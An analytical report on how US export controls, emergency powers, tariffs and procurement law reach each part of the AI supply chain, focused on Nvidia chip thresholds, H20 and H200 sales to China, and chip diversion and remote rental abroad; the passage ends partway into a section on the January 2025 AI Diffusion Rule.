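# How far US policy can control the AI supply chain, and what that control does to competition

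## The parts of the AI supply chain and the laws that reach them

The AI supply chain is everything needed to build and run an artificial intelligence system: the machines that make chips, the chips themselves, data centres and their electricity, trained models, and the people who build and use those models. A developer trains a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to set the model's numerical parameters, or weights. The developer then runs the finished model for customers, who usually reach it over the internet.

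Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced parts of this chain from China, and in 2026 it began to restrict who abroad may use certain American models. Few of the laws behind these measures mention AI, and several date from the Cold War. Each gives the government a lever, meaning a specific legal or commercial power over one part of the chain. The levers differ greatly in strength, partly because of the laws themselves and partly because of who owns each part of the chain.

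### From chipmaking machines to users

Five companies lead the market for chipmaking machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. *Beyond Chips*, a paper from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, uses industry figures for 2024 to put the American share of value added at 41 per cent and the European and Japanese shares at 24 per cent each. ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A rival therefore cannot appear quickly.

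Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips on contract for the firms that design them. Engineers label each generation of the manufacturing process in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. According to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading AI chip company and leading contract chipmaker. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung hold about 85 per cent of that market, and the American firm Micron holds the rest.

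American companies dominate chip design. The American Action Forum estimates that Nvidia had 67 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, Google 18 per cent and Amazon 11 per cent, apparently counted by chip designer. Huawei has a small but growing share. But Nvidia owns no advanced factory. One of its processors may combine an American design, Taiwanese fabrication, Korean memory and Dutch lithography, so American control over the finished chip depends on companies subject to other governments' laws. China's leverage is in refining raw materials. Rhodium Group ranks it as the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials, and Beijing restricted exports of two of them, gallium and germanium, in 2023 in response to American chip controls.

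Data centres in the United States had 75 per cent of global AI computing capacity in April 2025, and those in China had 15 per cent, according to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI cited by Rhodium Group. But the United States is short of electricity. Rhodium Group projects that in 2030 China will have enough power for 280 gigawatts of data centres running American hardware, more than double the US figure. China is short of chips, and its own use more power. A leading Huawei system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same work. Allowing for that, China could still power the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts.

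Many developers rent computing instead of owning it. Big American cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, lead this business, and Chinese providers have so far won almost none of the AI cloud market outside China. Renting lets a customer use a chip without receiving any hardware. Lawyers call this remote access, and laws that Congress wrote with shipments in mind are hard to apply to it.

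American developers also lead in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Rhodium Group notes that every model to set a new high on Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models three to fourteen months behind. The best American models are closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights private and sell access through a hosted service. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025, and American models for 31 per cent. Downloads show how widely models spread rather than their quality or revenue, but they matter for control because users keep the copies they download.

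Market shares do not measure talent. Skilled researchers work in both the United States and China, move between employers, and tend to go where the chips are. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's shortage of computing power had caused its gaps in talent, models and applications. Users are even more spread out, because many companies run several models at once. They send routine work to cheap Chinese models, which Rhodium Group says can cut the cost of running AI by as much as 90 per cent. These companies can change model suppliers with far less effort than replacing hardware would take.

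### Why some parts are easier to govern

In February 2024, before most of the controls now in dispute, Sastry and colleagues named four properties that make computing power a good target for regulation. Large-scale computing is *detectable* because it needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. It is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwanted user. It is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Its *supply is concentrated* in a few companies, so a government has few to monitor.

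The paper rated computing power (compute) against the other things that go into an AI system, and against the trained model that comes out:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

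These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Unlike a chip, a file can be used by many people at once, and removing the original of a paper or a set of weights does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Talent is also hard to control, because privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what a government may do to researchers.

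The "medium" rating for how easily people can be excluded from trained models seems to average two very different cases. A developer that keeps its weights private can close a customer's account within minutes, while one that has published them can't exclude anyone. Use is also harder to police than training, because regulators are much more likely to notice the industrial site needed to train a frontier model than the comparatively little hardware needed to run one copy of it.

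Even chips can go undetected, because a crate of processors passing through a third country is easier to hide than a data centre drawing 100 megawatts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that export controls depend on three abilities they do not provide: checking who uses a chip after its sale, spotting diversion (a controlled item reaching a user or country for which it was not licensed), and keeping restricted parties from renting the same computing power. He adds that much of this leverage depends on the concentration of chip manufacturing, which may not last long enough for better monitoring technology to be developed and installed.

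### The main legal powers

Most American controls on AI rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the President to license exports on national security and foreign policy grounds. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which countries, users and uses. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 legal memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, shows how broad these rules are. BIS lists more than 3,000 controlled items, including advanced chips. It also keeps an Entity List of companies and individuals whose suppliers need a licence, and it can require Americans to get a licence before they help with certain kinds of chipmaking in China. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national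 inside the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export.

BIS can impose export controls quickly by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for stated exports without a general rule or public consultation. Nvidia received one on 26 August 2022, covering certain chips bound for China and Russia, and it took effect immediately. In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to models, restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones from the American developer Anthropic. However, the EAR generally do not cover software or data that its owner has published without restricting further distribution, and the constitutional protection of speech makes this large gap difficult to close.

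The foreign direct product rule, part of the EAR, extends American licensing to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. American machines are common in advanced chip factories everywhere, so BIS can require a Taiwanese manufacturer to obtain a licence before it ships chips to a listed Chinese company. The rule lets Washington influence parts of the chain where the leading firms are foreign, as long as those firms need American suppliers more than they need the Chinese customer.

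The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 covers dealings with foreigners more broadly. Once the President has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he may investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions under US jurisdiction that involve a foreign country or national. President Biden relied on it in 2023 when he ordered rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The statute exempts "information" and "informational materials", and in 2024 the Institute for Law & AI considered it unsettled whether the exemption covers sending model weights overseas.

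At home, the broadest power comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which has three working parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the President make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, but he must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the need cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII, among other things, gives the government a broad right to demand information from industry and allows voluntary agreements between companies. The Institute for Law & AI notes that firms acting under such an agreement have a defence against antitrust suits.

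The Defense Production Act (DPA) is more limited than its reputation suggests. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used Title I to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, but the Institute for Law & AI found no attempt in that period to use it to hold a product back. It is unclear whether the Act could force a developer to change or withhold a model, although the government has threatened to use it against Anthropic.

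Most of the Act also expires periodically unless Congress renews it. It lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, moved the next expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed a stopgap law on 2 September that runs to the same date, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that he invoked the Act for oil production on 22 October. A few sections, including the one on voluntary agreements, have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but limit Title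 I to declared emergencies and disasters.

Tariffs affect the supply chain by raising prices. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President tax or limit imports once the Commerce Department has found that they threaten national security. The burden falls first on the importer, so the section cannot by itself stop a sale between two foreign companies. A government can also combine a tariff with an export licence. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the Trump administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 AI processor while placing a 25 per cent tariff on it.

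Procurement law covers companies that want government business. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act lets the President set purchasing policy. The Institute for Law & AI judged that safety conditions in federal AI contracts would probably be upheld by courts, which require only a reasonably close link between the conditions and economy and efficiency in purchasing. A company can avoid the conditions by giving up the contracts. The government could also forbid its contractors to deal with companies that refuse the conditions, a step the Institute called novel and aggressive but likely to survive in court.

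### Judging how much control a lever gives

How useful a power is in practice depends on four things: whether the law reaches the activity, whether the government can detect and stop it, how fast users can substitute (replace a restricted item with one that the restriction does not reach), and what the control costs and who pays.

Control is absolute when the law covers the activity, the government can stop nearly every breach, and users would need years to find an adequate substitute. It is partial when the law applies and enforcement has an effect, but leaks or substitutes mean the restriction only delays users, raises their costs or reduces the quantity they get. It is negligible when the law does not cover the activity, when officials cannot see or stop it, or when users can switch at once to something about as good. The grade can vary with the target, since a state-backed Chinese laboratory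 has ways around a chip ban that a small company lacks.

The grade does not account for cost, so the government may have absolute control of something even when that control costs more than it is worth. But cost affects how long a control lasts, because suppliers lobby against rules that lose them customers and allies tire of enforcing restrictions that hurt their own firms.

The Institute for Law & AI provides the best support for the view that Washington already holds extensive power over AI firms, in a memorandum covering eleven groups of existing authorities. But when the Institute asked whether these could add up to a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI, its short answer was "no". Chatham House, the London think tank, argues that denying China hardware will largely fail to stop its progress, because smugglers get chips through and developers learn to do more with less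 hardware. The American Action Forum argues more mildly that controls slow an adversary without stopping it, as the West's Cold War restrictions on technology did. Chatham House also argues for combining limits on the computing power used for training, on the queries people may run on a model, and on who may use frontier systems through the cloud, because evading all of these at once is much harder than evading one or two. Rhodium Group would add allies, arguing that the United States cannot match China's scale alone.

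The first of these positions depends on whether officials can use a legal power against a company willing to go to court, or whether the power exists only on paper. The case for denial depends on how quickly the target can find substitutes, since a two-year delay may matter a great deal in a field that changes every few months. The argument for layered controls holds only if the controls fail independently. A Chinese company might use one well-disguised foreign subsidiary to rent chips, open a cloud account and buy access to a model, which would defeat all three controls.

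## Limits on selling advanced AI chips to China

The United States has changed its limit on selling AI chips to China several times since 2022, even though chips should be the easiest part of the AI supply chain to control. Nvidia has twice designed chips to fit just under the limit. Washington banned one of those chips in 2025, allowed it again three months later, and then made it possible to sell a much faster one. By November 2026, about 600,000 of the faster chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let most of them in.

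### How a chip becomes controlled

BIS decides whether a chip needs a licence mainly from its speed. AI software spends most of its time multiplying numbers and adding up the results, and a chip does this faster when the numbers are short and imprecise. A raw count of operations per second would therefore depend on which length of number the manufacturer chose to quote. BIS corrects for this with a score, total processing performance (TPP):

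TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles it because engineers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Manufacturers usually publish the doubled figure, so in practice the score is the published speed times the length of the numbers in bits. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts.

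Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers for the H100, its leading AI chip when the controls began. That figure assumes that half the data are zeros, which the chip can skip. BIS ignores this shortcut, which halves the figure to 989.5 trillion. Multiplying that by 16, the number of bits, gives a TPP of 15,832. The H200 has the same processor with faster and larger memory, and Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a guide from a data-centre contractor, gives it the same TPP. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, performs 148 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368.

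BIS also uses a second measure, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. The H100 and H200 each have 814 square millimetres of this silicon and a density of about 19.4. The H20 uses silicon of the same size with most of its computing power switched off, so its density is 2.9.

A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it meets any row of this table:

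| | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper tier | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower tier | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower tier | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials presume they will approve licences for most controlled destinations but refuse them for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The presumption of refusal also depends on who owns the buyer, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore faces the same standard as its parent in Beijing.

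Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without presuming approval or refusal. When BIS moved some chips to this standard in January 2026, it expected 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal.

### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the rules

The letter Nvidia received in August 2022 stopped sales of its two best data-centre chips to China. BIS replaced it with a general rule on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the chip controls applied to China alone, and licence applications faced a presumption of denial. The link-speed test made some sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly swap results.

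The 2022 rule restricted only chips that reached both the computing and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia needed to change only one feature. Its older A100 scored 4,992 on computing performance and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 and sold the chip as the A800. It also slowed the links on the H100, which ran at 900, and sold that version as the H800. Neither chip lost any computing speed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on H800s. BIS later defended imposing the 2022 rule quickly, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips. Even so, Chinese buyers could legally buy the A800 for about a year and the H800, which came out later, for about seven months.

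The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the link-speed test with a test of performance density, which it described as a way to preempt future workarounds. Without the density test, a manufacturer could sell several small chips, each below the 4,800 threshold, for the customer to combine. BIS also began to require notice of certain exports just below the restricted level, and extended the licence requirement to more countries and to Chinese-owned companies wherever they were.

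Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 at which the last row of the table would apply.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until October 2023 |
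| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed, but its memory is faster. Memory speed often limits how fast a finished model runs, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory to generate an answer. Neither TPP nor density measures memory speed, so by 2024 Chinese companies could freely buy a chip that was poor for training but very good for serving users. This gap in the rules was likely to grow. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the computing speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years on 16-bit numbers, while memory speed and size take more than three years to double.

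Two later rules dealt more with memory and manufacturing than with finished chips. In December 2024 BIS put high-bandwidth memory itself on the control list, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. In January 2025 it told chip factories and packaging firms to check more carefully whom they were making advanced chips for.

### The H20 ban and the revenue share

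On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, which Nvidia disclosed to investors on 15 April. The government's is-informed letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. The H20 still passed the published tests, so officials had in effect added a memory test for one manufacturer. Nvidia had built the chip only for China, so it had to write off billions of dollars of stock and purchase commitments.

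The administration reversed course within about three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it that they would grant licences. On 11 August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and that AMD would do the same for its China chip, the MI308.

This arrangement had a weak legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge a fee for a licence application. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected to receive 15 per cent or more, but that the government had not published a regulation to put this into effect. The deal also weakened the security argument for the April ban. A payment to the Treasury did not make the H20 any safer to sell in August, so the reversal made sense on security grounds only if officials had changed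 their view of the danger.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had hidden functions for tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia denied it. Chinese authorities then pressed companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in late October.

### The terms for selling the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into force on 15 January 2026. It moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their total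 memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, so the Bureau seems to have set the TPP limit to fit the two chips it meant to allow.

The new ceiling on TPP is more than four times the old licensing threshold and nearly nine times the H20's score. It also adds memory speed, the feature that the published tests had missed. But an exporter still needs a licence for each sale, and has to meet these conditions among others:

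- American customers must not wait longer for any of the exporter's advanced chips because of the sale, and production for China must not take factory capacity from them.
- The total computing power of the product sent to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer and its users must have no military, intelligence or weapons purpose.
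- A buyer that rents out the chips must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other countries.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips match the application.

The cap is half of a chip's cumulative US shipments since it first went on sale, so a company that had shipped a million H200s to American customers could send 500,000 to China. The conditions on use are much harder for BIS to check because they apply after delivery. For example, a buyer that runs a cloud service must not pass models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not name. BIS can read the buyer's written procedures, but it can't easily detect someone copying a model out of a Chinese data centre.

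Under the rule, case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, while shipments from other countries remain under a presumption of denial. Taiwan makes the H200, so the chips must enter the United States for testing before they go to China. This lets the government collect the 25 per cent as an import tariff when they arrive, which avoids an explicit tax on exports.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in the agency's announcement that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia chips and software will stay dependent on them, and that Huawei will lose the sales. This can work only if Chinese companies take delivery of the chips in large numbers.

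### What happened to the H200 sales

Washington cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok owner ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* puts the approvals for those three alone at more than 400,000 chips.

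A New York Times investigation, reported by Cybernews, casts doubt on the checks on buyers. One approved buyer, New Matrix, gave an address in an industrial park near Beijing where reporters found no staff or office equipment. Its owners had ties to a private equity firm already under American restrictions, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front. The Times described dozens of questionable approvals, which suggests that officials did not look closely at ownership even though the rules require them to consider it.

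But Beijing was unwilling. On the day BIS posted the rule, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). Six months later, on 14 July 2026, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

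In August China began granting its own import licences case by case, and the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, and around 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission.

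On 17 November Nvidia announced $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers all licensed products of the H200's generation, so it is an upper limit on H200 sales. Nvidia also announced that it had stopped shipping to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason.

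The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Revenue of $2.4 billion from 600,000 chips would mean a price of $4,000 each, but press reports before the sales began put the price at about $27,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 chips. Nvidia may not have counted the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the figure of 600,000 may be too high. The revenue figure is more reliable because Nvidia is accountable to investors for it.

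A government can block a sale without anyone else's agreement, as long as its companies obey and no other supplier steps in, but it needs the buyer's government to cooperate for a sale to go ahead. Washington blocked sales in 2022 and 2023, with clear effect on direct sales, but in 2026 it could not make China accept chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

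China has its own reason to refuse Nvidia chips, since it gives up computing power now in return for a larger domestic industry later. A company that can't get enough Nvidia chips will buy Huawei's and adapt its software to them, which makes the next Huawei chip easier to sell. Requiring most of the licensed chips to stay abroad is a compromise, because Chinese companies can still use them over a network while domestic suppliers keep much of the mainland market.

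BIS made that compromise harder on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule requires a licence for chips in any data centre that provides such customers with significant computing power. The limits on direct sales may also change again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that, in the same week, President Trump suggested Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

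### How much AI computing power China has

No public source counts every AI chip in China, so estimates come from different methods and don't fully agree. Converting them into one unit, the computing speed of an H100, makes them easier to compare.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 quintillion 16-bit operations a second in mid-2025, which equals about 800,000 H100s. The figure measures installed capacity, including older equipment, rather than capacity in use. The ministry does not divide it between foreign and domestic chips.

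Epoch AI estimated that the United States had 75 per cent of world AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China had 15 per cent, based on public records of large AI computing clusters. The records covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese operators have reasons not to publicise what they own, so China's true share could be well above or below 15 per cent. If both estimates are about right, the United States had roughly 4 million H100 equivalents and China had 800,000. The figures count chips by location, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

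The split between imported and domestic chips in China is even less certain. According to the American Action Forum, chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon provided 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. That leaves at most 4 per cent for all other designers, including AMD and every Chinese firm. If China had 15 per cent of the world's capacity, domestic chips could make up at most a little more than a quarter of its share, and imports would make up the rest. This ceiling is rough because the two sources measured different things eight months apart, and a count by chip designer may miss some smaller Chinese firms.

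Yearly sales and output can check that result:

| Batch of chips | Number | H100 equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales to China in 2024, industry estimate | More than 1 million | 150,000 or more |
| Huawei's AI chip output in 2025, Kessler's ceiling | 200,000 | About 160,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 600,000 |

Kessler gave the Huawei figure to Congress in June 2025, and press reports later that year put the output higher. The conversion assumes that every Huawei chip was its best one, the Ascend 910C, so it gives an upper limit on the computing power of that number of chips. It understates the H20, which is worth more for running models than its TPP implies because it has fast memory. If the count in the last row is right, the chips in Hong Kong have about three-quarters as much computing power as China's official total for mid-2025. Admitting them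 would add more to China's capacity in the short run than several years of Huawei output at the 2025 rate.

The limits also determine how powerful each chip sold to China can be. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best chip under American control with the best one outside it and found that the proposed policy change would shrink the gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Those ratios are consistent with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 56,000 for Nvidia's best chip of 2025, against 2,368 for the H20 and 15,832 for the H200.

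A fixed threshold becomes stricter each year because the best chips keep improving. If their speed doubles every 1.43 years, they become about seven times as fast in four years. President Trump's suggestion for the Blackwell would work differently. A permanent lag of two or three years would leave China's permitted chips behind by a factor of about 2.6 to 4.3, and the gap would stop growing.

### Whether the limits slow China or speed up its industry

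The first argument that the limits work is that China has much less computing power than America, perhaps a fifth as much, and most of it seems to come from chips that American firms designed. Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap, because Huawei and SMIC have a small fraction of TSMC's advanced capacity. Chinese developers themselves describe a shortage. DeepSeek's founder reportedly admitted it to investors, even though he had every incentive to reassure them. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also sought hundreds of thousands of H200s in 2026, more than three years into the controls, which they probably would not have done if domestic chips met their needs.

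Opponents of the controls argue that the United States gave up a lasting hold on the Chinese market for a temporary lead. Before 2022, Chinese cloud companies had little reason to buy unproven domestic chips. The controls gave them one, and each policy reversal in Washington made relying on Nvidia riskier. Domestic chipmakers gained customers, revenue and the feedback that improves later products. Chinese developers also learned to use less computing power. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards making models cheaper to run, compress and adapt.

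That account probably gives the controls too much credit. China named chip self-sufficiency as a national goal years before 2022, and Huawei introduced its first Ascend 910 in 2019. In 2026, Beijing kept out most of the H200s even after Washington had agreed to sell them, so it was willing to protect its chipmakers with its own import rules. But American restrictions may have made private companies more willing to accept domestic chips. Alibaba and Tencent might have put up much more resistance to an order to buy them in 2021, when Nvidia's supply looked safe.

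Export limits can reduce China's computing power at once and also encourage a domestic chip industry, which would take years to make up the difference. The disagreement over the limits is therefore largely about timing. Someone who expects the next two or three years to decide the AI competition has good reason to accept a stronger Huawei in 2030, but losing the Chinese market should be a bigger concern for those who expect the contest to last decades.

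Nobody can observe how China would have fared without the controls, but some evidence would help to separate their effect on chip imports from their effect on domestic production. The most direct would be a yearly comparison, in H100 equivalents, of the imports China lost and the domestic chips it gained. Investment records could show whether domestic chip projects sped up after each American rule more than projects in Chinese industries that had the same state support but no foreign restrictions. Comparing H100 rental prices inside and outside China would show how severe the shortage is.

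The best test of whether substitution has taken hold would be whether Chinese companies still chose Huawei over Nvidia's H200 if neither government restricted their purchases. The 2026 sales can't settle this because Beijing's quotas limited what companies could buy, so they don't reflect free choices. The queue in Hong Kong suggests that demand for Nvidia chips remains strong, although some of it may be stockpiling against the next ban.

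Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison for software, counting how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around major US policy events. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States, and the difference was largest around export controls that directly limited computing power. This is evidence that the controls changed what Chinese developers did, but it is weaker evidence about chips, because copying a software project costs almost nothing and a chip factory costs billions. New Chinese models released in the same years could also have drawn developers to those projects, regardless of US policy.

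## Chips and computing power reached through third countries

A Chinese company can still end up using a chip that an American company lawfully exported to Malaysia or Singapore. Someone may send the chip on to China without a licence, which is called diversion, or the Chinese company may rent it over a network while it stays where it is. Diversion has always broken American rules, but many companies treated renting as legal until BIS restricted it in November 2026. Four days before BIS released the restriction, Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips and that American authorities suspect of diverting them.

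### How much computing power China gets this way

No government publishes a count of diverted chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000. If all of those had been H100s, their computing power would equal about a sixth of the capacity that China's industry ministry reported for mid-2025. The estimated range is wide because researchers rely on reported deals and resale offers, and nobody knows what share of the smuggling these cover.

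In a diversion case, a company outside China usually buys hardware and declares a lawful destination, but the hardware then goes somewhere else. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed for suspected diversion of this kind. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), servers that passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia may have continued to another destination.

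Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad because of a gap in the US export rules. Since October 2023, exporting these chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China has required a licence, and BIS guidance in May 2026 confirmed that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But BIS had also advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. A Chinese company therefore could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent them in a data centre that a Malaysian company owned. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law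 Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projects that remote access to computing power rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* takes these figures from a Nikkei Asia report. Rental contracts are private, so nobody outside the industry can check the projection against the amount actually rented.

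The two routes are also hard to tell apart from the outside. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. If he is right, the companies could have rented those chips legally in Southeast Asia or used smuggled ones in China.

An operator can cut off a rented chip within minutes, and an inspector can visit the data center, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working for its new owner. This is an argument for tolerating rentals, since a developer that depends on them can lose them when American policy changes. But the developer keeps any model it has already trained, so the case for tolerance is stronger for companies that need rented chips every day to serve customers than for companies that rent them for a single training run.

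### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration tried to deal with smuggling and renting together in its last week in office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips going to any country in the world and then divided countries into three tiers:

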